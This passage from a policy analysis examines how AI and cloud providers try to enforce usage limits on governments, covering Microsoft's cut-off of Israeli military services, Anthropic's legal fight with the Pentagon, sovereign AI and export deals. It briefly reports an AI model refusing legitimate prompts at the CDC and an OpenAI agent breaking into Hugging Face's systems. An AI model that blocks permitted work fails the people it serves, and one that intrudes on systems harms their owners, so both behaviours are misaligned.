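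The summary also leaves out the departures in Israel. In May, Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft's Israeli sales office, was leaving after the investigation, along with several managers from its governance department. Microsoft France temporarily took charge of the office. GeekWeek's *Microsoft zwolnił szefa w Izraelu. Chmura Azure inwigilowała Palestyńczyków* reports that Microsoft's own notice confirmed only the change of leadership and praised Haimovich's work. Globes also reported that headquarters then investigated other military units and found further use that it believed broke the terms. If so, the September cut-off addressed only some of the breaches.

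Microsoft's Israeli defence business has shrunk but not ended. In October 2025 the Israeli army still relied largely on Microsoft's servers. By May 2026, according to estimates in Globes, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with mainly simple products such as desktop software. Globes expected the ministry to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Middle East Eye later reported a contract for software licences worth about $125 million, signed in 2024 and running until 2027, which it found in an Israeli budget document, according to Madhyamam, a Malayalam-language news outlet. This may be a separate agreement from the one due for renewal in 2026, since the document does not specify which software the ministry bought or which units use it.

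Either way, Microsoft now has less to withhold if it finds another breach.

### What would have caught the breach earlier

Microsoft could have started its checks with the plan it reportedly received. When a signals intelligence agency proposes to move most of its data to a commercial cloud, the provider should ask whose data it is and how the agency collected it. Someone outside the sales team should judge the answer, because the salespeople stand to gain from the contract. Microsoft had a financial interest in the customer it was supposed to check, as it did with G42, in which it had invested.

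Microsoft could then have used business records to decide when to ask further questions, without anyone opening a file. A request for a special system in another country is a good reason to ask for an explanation. So is a rapid rise in an intelligence unit's storage, even though it does not prove mass surveillance. The provider should write down these triggers before signing the contract, so that a manager cannot dismiss each one as normal growth.

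Unless someone examines the data, the provider has to accept the customer's word. An independent inspector with a security clearance could look at samples and tell the provider only whether they fit the agreed use. Unit 8200 might well refuse, since its files would reveal its methods and targets. The contract could let the provider suspend the service if it did, so the provider would not have to prove what was in files it could not read. This clause would matter even more if the service used confidential computing, which hides data from the provider even while it is being processed.

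Employees working with a military customer also need someone outside the local office to report to. If they hold clearances, that person may need a clearance too. Journalists, researchers and the people under surveillance should have a similar channel, because they may learn of a breach before the provider does. In this case, Microsoft's fullest information came from intelligence sources who spoke to reporters.

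A provider has to respond before the partner can move its data. Microsoft announced its second review nine days after the Guardian's report and disabled services almost six weeks after that, by which time the partner had reportedly moved the data. Microsoft could have acted on a credible allegation by stopping new uploads and AI processing within days, then investigated before deciding whether to restore them.

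Freezing the stored files would have preserved evidence, but cutting an army off from its intelligence in wartime could lead to deaths and persuade other governments never to use a foreign cloud. A provider could instead keep its own records of what the customer stored and when, and let the customer retrieve its files under supervision, though the customer could then move to another provider and carry on.

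A provider therefore needs to decide on its goal before it acts. Microsoft's stated aim was to keep its technology out of mass surveillance, and the same response could have done that if it had been faster. Stopping the surveillance itself would have required Israel to change its policy, or other suppliers to refuse the same work.

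## Holding limits against a stronger customer, the US military

Microsoft mainly risked losing business when it disabled services for Israel's defence ministry. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, risked more in its dispute with the Pentagon because the customer was its own government. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon responded by banning Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work.

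### What the military had accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, models made for national security work, on platforms run by other contractors. That July its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help the department adopt AI. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied largely on undisputed facts.

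The limits were part of a usage policy that the platform contractors had agreed to. By January 2026 this policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which press reports usually call fully autonomous weapons.

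Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means or see the military's prompts. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring could not block requests. Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. Anthropic was in nearly the same position as a provider that has placed its weights on a partner's secured system.

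The limits caused no trouble at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

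Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI can do things that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold thousands of separate records about a person, more than anyone has time to read together, and a model could combine them into a detailed account of that person's life.

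Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". This matters in a negotiation because better models could remove a technical objection but not a moral one.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in how it fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably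 see it as a dangerous delay. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Michael later described the limits more broadly, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The court record describes only two remaining restrictions, so he may have been referring to terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

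### From a questioned operation to a ban

In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that they did so with Claude's help. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin's order does not name the operation, so it is unclear whether this was the Maduro raid.

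The record also does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's performance. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Michael's memo called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, so by his account the operation broke neither limit.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the second would have the military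 rely on a company that the first labelled a security risk.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to military work.

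The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". They did not reach a deal. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

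The dispute was therefore about whether Anthropic would accept new terms. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and Lin's ruling did not depend on any such breach. But because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, the lack of a known breach is weak evidence that the military kept to the limits.

### Why two courts disagreed

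The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation, then upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

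| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
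| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |
| Whether milder measures would have worked | No sign that the Pentagon considered them | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin read the statute in her case as a defence against covert attacks. She reasoned that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company a likely saboteur. She also rejected the Pentagon's main technical argument, made in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it had no access to deployed models. It dropped the argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

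Before the hearing, the D.C. Circuit judges asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, but it decides beforehand which tasks to train the model to refuse.

The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training restrictions into it. National Law Review explains that the judges thought the law concerned what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to block work the department considered authorised (Associated Press, 2026).

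This fear had some basis. The court noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had discussed one such incident, in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained restrictions can block legitimate work, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a military model.

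The courts disagreed about supply chain risk because the two laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit even accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. The difference in wording does not explain their disagreement about free speech, since both courts applied the same Constitution to mostly the same events.

One reason is that Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which were far broader than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order. A ban that covers agencies with no military role looks more like punishment than a decision to stop buying a product for military systems does.

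Both courts also pointed to a long period without conflict. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, so it thought the refused contract term was the cause. Lin noted that the two limits had been in force for about two years without retaliation, so she thought the cause was the public criticism. Anthropic announced its refusal and criticised the Pentagon's position on the same day, so the timing can't show which of the two was the cause.

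Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation, because he threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the term. But his announcement condemned the company's "arrogance" and ideology, which supports Lin's view that he also wanted to make an example of it. He probably had both motives.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive or deceptive conduct, because the surrounding words in the law describe hostile acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction in good faith.

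On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

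Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December.

The California ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

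For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while civilian agencies can still use it. According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether the ban covers a contractor's accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract, and some companies will probably drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe. The ruling could therefore drive away customers whom the ban does not cover.

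### What rivals gave the Pentagon

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (Huamani, 2026). By June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Claude-based systems to other providers, Michael said, and was installing OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported his figure and gave 29 September as the deadline for removing the remaining Claude-based systems.

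Michael also said the change had caused minimal disruption. He had led the negotiations and had good reason to play down any problems, and no independent assessment of the replacements supports or contradicts his claim.

Under Hegseth's January order, contracts with OpenAI and Google should contain the "any lawful use" clause. The Pentagon must still obey the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the laws of war, but the clause gives the supplier no additional limit to enforce. The department's own lawyers decide first whether a use is legal, and a court may never review a classified programme. If Congress or those lawyers widened what counts as lawful, the contract would allow more without anyone renegotiating it.

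A supplier can accept this clause and still build safeguards into its product. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed to a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. He was writing about a competitor just after losing the customer, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguard works. However well it works, the clause would give the Pentagon a strong argument for having it removed if it blocked a use the department considered lawful.

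The D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens that argument. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could threaten OpenAI or Google with the same designation. National Law Review suggests that the ruling could also reach software companies that can push updates or cut off customers for not paying. A provider's own government could then treat the features it uses to enforce limits abroad as a security risk.

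### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The case for leaving these decisions to the government is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary. If every supplier set its own rules, soldiers would also have to remember which tasks were allowed with each tool, and a company could change its rules during a war.

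*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. This concern is serious, because if a Pentagon planning system depends on Claude and the next version refuses part of the work, the planners have a problem whatever Anthropic's motives.

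Anthropic agrees that the government makes military decisions, but argues that refusing to sell a product for a particular use is different from commanding an army. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that dislikes the model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin made the same point in March, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in the Associated Press's *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’* (2026).

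Democratic accountability also involves Congress, not just the defence secretary. Congress writes the laws that determine which uses are lawful, and it could forbid autonomous weapons or the bulk analysis of Americans' data. Until it does, an "all lawful uses" clause leaves new questions to the department that wants to use the technology. Anthropic set limits where Congress had not, but nobody elected Anthropic, and a less scrupulous company could use the same freedom to impose limits that serve only its own interests.

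The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that could interfere with an operation already under way, but according to undisputed evidence, Anthropic could not. It is weaker against a supplier that states its limits before signing and helps the customer leave. The Pentagon tests each Claude model before installing it, although government lawyers argued at a July hearing that models are too large and opaque to check as thoroughly as hardware. If they are right, the models that replaced Claude can't be checked that thoroughly either.

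It is reasonable for the government to decide what its forces may do and for the supplier to decide what it will sell. For this to work, the contract needs clear limits, a process for urgent exceptions and enough time for the customer to switch suppliers. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic had fairly clear limits, but the proposed exception process became a grievance, and the two sides argued over the terms for leaving only after the relationship had broken down.

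### Whether the limits failed

On one reading, the limits failed because the Pentagon could punish Anthropic and buy elsewhere. The Pentagon could take far more away from Anthropic than Anthropic could from the Pentagon. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its July 2025 agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation.

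Anthropic refused the clause despite the punishment, and in November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on Nasdaq, according to Adevărul. Lin had blocked the broadest measures within a month, so this outcome does not prove the threat was empty. A smaller company, or one that lost the first court hearing, might have had to choose between its limits and its survival. In her August order, Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and other suppliers can learn from that example even though Anthropic survived.

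The Pentagon's alternatives were also weaker in February than Hegseth suggested. His department took months to replace Claude, and it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays. The Pentagon's outside option was poor in the short run but improved as rivals installed their models. The military's dependence on Claude therefore gave Anthropic temporary leverage, which the Pentagon would have removed by carrying out its threat to compel supply.

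On the other reading, the refusal succeeded because it kept Claude out of the disputed uses. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was still using Claude, he replied that it was not doing so for war activities or for "those things that they refuse to do". His answer did not rule out other work, but it gives this reading some support.

Nobody has shown that the Pentagon would have used Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons if Anthropic had agreed, which weakens the evidence. The department wanted the freedom to decide, but that does not prove it had a programme planned. If it had none, Anthropic gave up military work to prevent a possible future use. Anthropic also could not monitor Claude during the phase-out, so it had to trust a customer that had just called it a national security risk.

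The refusal also has the same weakness as Microsoft's cut-off in Israel. If another company's model can do the work under an "all lawful uses" clause, Anthropic has done little for the Americans the surveillance limit was meant to protect.

Both readings can be right because they concern different goals. The limits no longer bind the Pentagon, but Anthropic still applies them to what it agrees to supply. Neither outcome shows that access to Claude secured the military's compliance. Before the dispute, the Pentagon may have followed the limits only because it did not want to break them. Once it decided that a supplier's limits were unacceptable in principle, access to a model it admired did not change its mind.

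Control over its decisions was a core interest for the Pentagon, but its earlier sacrifices would not have revealed this. The Pentagon showed how much it valued that control only when Anthropic said no, and it then gave up a tool that its own secretary had praised.

The government has kept working with Anthropic where the two limits are not at stake. In April, weeks after the ban, White House officials and Amodei discussed collaboration on the company's Mythos model, and news reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Organisations in an early trial of Mythos reported at least 129,000 confirmed software vulnerabilities in four months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), although Anthropic has not said how many were serious or how many have been fixed.

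## Keeping leverage when partners have alternatives

The Pentagon moved most of its Claude-based systems to other suppliers within about four months. The interior ministry would probably need longer, but a multi-year contract gives it time. In the compliance condition, each step towards a replacement raises *a*, the yearly value of the ministry's outside option.

Suppose that value is 60 in the first year, 75 in the second and 90 from then on. If the ministry expects the improvement, it knows it will soon lose little by being cut off, so in the first year the deal deters only a breach worth up to about 15.5, instead of 54. A provider's leverage can therefore be weak from the start, even if the partner has no good alternative yet.

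### How partners reduce their dependence

Many governments now want AI models, data and computing equipment under domestic control, an aim they call sovereign AI. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted roughly 40 government-backed projects in about 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes a later index of 139 projects, 50 of them language models. Developers have disclosed how they built 40 of these models: 17 from scratch, 19 on an existing open model and four both ways.

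These projects don't make a country independent. India's government allocates subsidised computing capacity from several suppliers, manages a collection of domestic data and funds models for Indian languages, but it still relies heavily on American chips. If one cloud company cut India off, the government could move work to another, but an American ban on chip exports would be much harder to get around. Buying from several American suppliers therefore protects a partner more against any one company than against the US government, which regulates them all.

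### What a trailing model can already do

The best closed models still outperform open ones, although *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for releasing models in tiers according to their safety, describes open models as rapidly closing the gap. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models but have less computing power than their American rivals. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶, a common threshold in AI regulation. But training compute is only a rough guide to how well a model performs.

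A provider's leverage depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives at the task it wants to forbid. Open models already handle a lot of commercial work. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report which found that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, all used Chinese open models. Anysphere built its own coding model on one. In August, 60% of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but its figures also leave out everyone who runs an open model on their own machines.

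Price is much of the appeal, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Restrictions can also drive customers away. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safety filters on closed models could not distinguish the defenders from the attacker. Hugging Face therefore turned to an open model, GLM 5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to an Nvidia account relayed in Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026).

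The interior ministry would mainly need to match faces and to transcribe and translate calls. A less advanced model could probably do all of this well enough, so threatening to withdraw the best model would give its provider little leverage. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that independent tests found Chinese models far easier than American ones to hijack and to manipulate into bypassing their safeguards. The risk of hijacking should worry a ministry that handles secrets, but the weaker safeguards would help it do what an American provider forbids.

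China may also limit what it shares. On 16 October its government proposed requiring licences to export the weights of its most advanced models, including any with at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Only four Chinese models were that large at the time. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the rules would exempt technology already in the public domain and give open-source exports a simpler procedure, such as automatic licensing. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so. Partners can keep using models they have already downloaded but can't be sure of getting later ones.

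A partner also needs chips to run the model, and China is a weaker rival in supplying them. ChinaTalk describes China as still short of computing power compared with the United States, which leaves it less to sell abroad, and the October proposal would also restrict exports of Chinese chip designs. But Chavez notes that Chinese companies increasingly offer complete, affordable AI systems in poorer countries. American chips therefore give a provider more leverage over a partner that wants to train large models than over one that wants to monitor a single city.

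### The American AI Exports Program

The United States created the American AI Exports Program by executive order to keep partners on American technology. Under the program, groups of companies put together complete AI packages for sale abroad. The government has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence".

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to include hardware or cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. An American company must lead each consortium. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, though the government can make exceptions. Companies based in or controlled from "countries of concern", a category defined in US law, cannot join a consortium or work for it as subcontractors or local partners. A package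 may include an open model, but not one developed by such a company.

In return, American officials promote the package to foreign buyers, and the sellers may get faster export licence reviews and referrals for federal loans. None of this guarantees a licence, financing or a sale.

Companies submitted 78 applications, and on 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that Salesforce also leads one. On 30 November, a second track opened for companies that are pursuing a particular deal and don't have to offer the full package.

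These participants are all sellers, and the programme's conditions fall mainly on them. A buyer appears to be free to run a Chinese model alongside the American package, unless its contract or an export licence forbids it. The programme can therefore deliver inducements, but someone still has to attach the usage restrictions.

The export programme may also add little to what partners can already get. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Chavez makes a similar point about India, where American cloud companies were already expanding. A partner that could buy the same service without the programme loses nothing by being expelled from it. Government-backed loans for a country that can't otherwise afford a data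 centre would give the provider more to withhold.

### Whether American control drives partners away

Chavez argues that much of the demand for sovereign AI comes from governments' fear that Washington will change its rules, restrict access or use their dependence against them. European officials talk of a technological "kill switch". The administration offers partners control over how they set up and use AI systems, but does not guarantee uninterrupted access to the underlying American technology. On this argument, each visible use of American leverage encourages partners to escape it. The Daily Sabah column, for example, cites the suspension of Anthropic's models in June as a reason for Türkiye to move essential public services to open models.

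Fear of being cut off is one of several motives for sovereign AI. Chavez lists six pressures behind it, including economic development and preserving national languages, which would exist even if every partner trusted Washington. The number of projects might also have grown because AI became more useful. The fear matters most where a government pays extra for a worse domestic service that it expects to be harder to cut off.

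*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that the United States can keep such partners close by giving up some control. It recommends offering American open models, encrypted computing in local data centres and a larger role for local companies. In Honduras, for instance, the California company MeetKai installed its system through the state telephone company. This gave MeetKai access to the government that it would have struggled to get alone.

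The think tank acknowledges that open models weaken safeguards and commercial control. An American open model would improve the ministry's outside option just as a Chinese one does. If the ministry would have used a Chinese model anyway, the provider loses little leverage by offering its own open model, and it may keep some commercial influence. But a partner that runs American software can still use it for forbidden surveillance, so a close relationship doesn't ensure compliance.

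### Contract terms that preserve leverage

A provider can slow its loss of leverage through the terms of the deal. Each remedy changes a different part of the deal and has its own weakness. The figures below start from the ministry's original deal, which has a ceiling of 54, unless otherwise stated.

Staged delivery lets the provider withhold whatever it hasn't yet delivered. If it ships chips in twelve batches, its leverage drops after the twelfth, on a date both sides know in advance, unless the partner still wants spare parts or newer chips. A rival can also win the contract by offering everything at once.

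A renewal date, like the expiry date in the Emirati rule, makes it easier to stop supplying a partner. If it raised q, the chance of a cut-off after a discovered breach, from 0.5 to 0.8, the ceiling would rise to about 86. But if one compliant partner in ten also lost access each year because of politics or delay, the ceiling would be about 41, lower than without the renewal date.

Outside audits raise p, the chance of finding a breach, if they are independent and unannounced. But many partners want sovereign AI precisely to keep foreigners out of their systems. An auditor that reports only whether the partner passed would reveal less, but the provider would have to trust a verdict it couldn't check.

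Graded penalties make the threat to punish small breaches more believable. If the provider would end the whole contract over only one in fifty minor breaches, that threat deters a gain of about 2.2. A one-year suspension imposed nine times in ten deters a gain of about 9.7. The US government took a graded approach in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A rich partner may treat a light penalty as a fee, so the penalty should grow with each repeat breach.

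Joint ownership gives the partner an investment to lose as well as a service. It can also make foreign control easier to accept, because the partner's own managers share that control. Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, extends the idea from data centres to joint production. Chavez argues that partners gain leverage this way, because keeping the network running becomes a shared problem. This also makes it harder for a provider to enforce a limit, since punishing the partner would damage the provider's own investment or supplies.

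Assurances against arbitrary withdrawal reduce w, the yearly chance that a compliant partner loses access. Chavez suggests clearer rules on suspension, and exit rights that let a partner keep operating if the relationship ends. Cutting w from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the ministry's ceiling from 15.4 to about 35. If the exit rights also raised the outside option from 60 to 70, the ceiling would still be about 27, so the trade could be worth making.

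A company can't make this promise on its government's behalf. The November rule also required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials saw a higher risk of diversion there. It exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements, but local companies now need a licence, even those with a perfect record.

If suppliers agree not to undercut a usage restriction, a partner gains less by switching between them. Such an agreement could have made it harder for Israel's Unit 8200 to replace Microsoft's cloud, and nuclear suppliers eventually coordinated in this way. The Commerce Department could require every consortium in its export programme to include the same basic restrictions. Coordination that companies arrange privately is legally riskier. According to the Manhattan Institute, leading AI companies are already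 asking Congress for protection from competition law so that they can cooperate on security threats. Even an agreement among all American suppliers would not bind Chinese suppliers or anyone who had already downloaded an open model.

### Sharing benefits in return for safety rules

Some researchers propose a much larger exchange, in which states accept common safety rules and receive a share of what advanced AI produces. One such proposal is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", whose name recalls Atoms for Peace. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on such exchanges, describes it as a coalition, probably led by the United States, that would regulate AI at home and prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. Members would receive benefits to compensate them for the burden of regulation.

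The essay lists many things the United States could share, from money and electricity grids to military protection. To control access to AI, the United States could offer models that are one to three generations old or built for a single purpose such as healthcare, limit their speed, monitor their use and keep the weights.

In exchange, an ally might stop AI weapons from spreading or tighten its export controls. A competitor might stop some high-risk development and promise not to steal model weights. A state that broke the agreement could face sanctions agreed in advance or lose assets that a third party holds in escrow until both sides have met their obligations. The essay also recommends small, reversible steps. China, for example, might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke its word.

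These proposals run into the same difficulty as smaller deals when they touch a core interest. The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient relative to the provider. To persuade another state to give up its advanced AI programme, the United States might have to share power, for example by giving that state a say in how the United States uses its strongest models. But a recipient that has gained power is harder to punish. If the United States kept that power, it might become strong enough to break its promises with few consequences, and other states, fearing this, might refuse to sign.

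The essay cites the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, as a precedent for strategic generosity. That aid strengthened alliances, but it didn't test whether states will restrict a technology they want in exchange for a share of its benefits. O'Keefe's coalition is only a proposal, so it provides no evidence that the exchange would work either.

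### A three-year deal interrupted by war

Existing deals run for several years. On 23 November the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 would go to Qatar's national AI company and the rest to data centres run by American companies. Qatar must control physical and remote access and check customers' identities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance throughout.

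In a similar but smaller hypothetical deal, a government buys 12,000 chips and receives 1,000 each quarter for three years. It agrees to keep them in named buildings, not to rent them to companies from a rival state, and not to use them to choose targets for air strikes. Each batch is worth 10 more to the government than anything it could buy elsewhere. War breaks out just after the sixth delivery.

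The provider can't take back the first 6,000 chips, so its leverage comes from the remaining six batches. In peacetime, with next year weighted at 0.9, those batches would be worth about 55 to the government. In a war the government might not survive, the weight could fall to 0.5, which would reduce their value to about 34. Even if the provider were certain to detect a breach and cut off supply, it would deter only breaches worth up to 34. If using the chips for targeting could save a city and was worth 200, the government would break the restriction.

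Suppose the government would earn 8 by renting spare chips to a company from the rival state. If the provider finds three breaches in ten and stops the remaining deliveries after half of those it finds, it can deter only gains of up to about 5. If the contract requires the provider to stop deliveries once an auditor confirms a breach, and the provider does so nine times in ten, that limit rises to about 9 and the government has reason to refuse the rental. But if bombing keeps inspectors away and they find only one breach in ten, the limit falls to about 3 even with this contract.

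| Remedy | What it can still do during the war | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Staged delivery | Deter breaches the government can afford to avoid | The provider may not want to withhold chips from an ally |
| Renewal at the end of year three | Very little | The date is too far away |
| Outside audits | Catch diversion and rentals | Inspectors may not be able to travel |
| Graded penalties | Delay one batch without abandoning the partner | They are too light to stop targeting |
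| Joint ownership | Very little | The government can take over the building |
| Assurances | Give the government less reason to look for another supplier | An unconditional promise would remove the penalty |
| Agreement among suppliers | Stop a rival from replacing a withheld batch | A supplier may break ranks to help its own ally |

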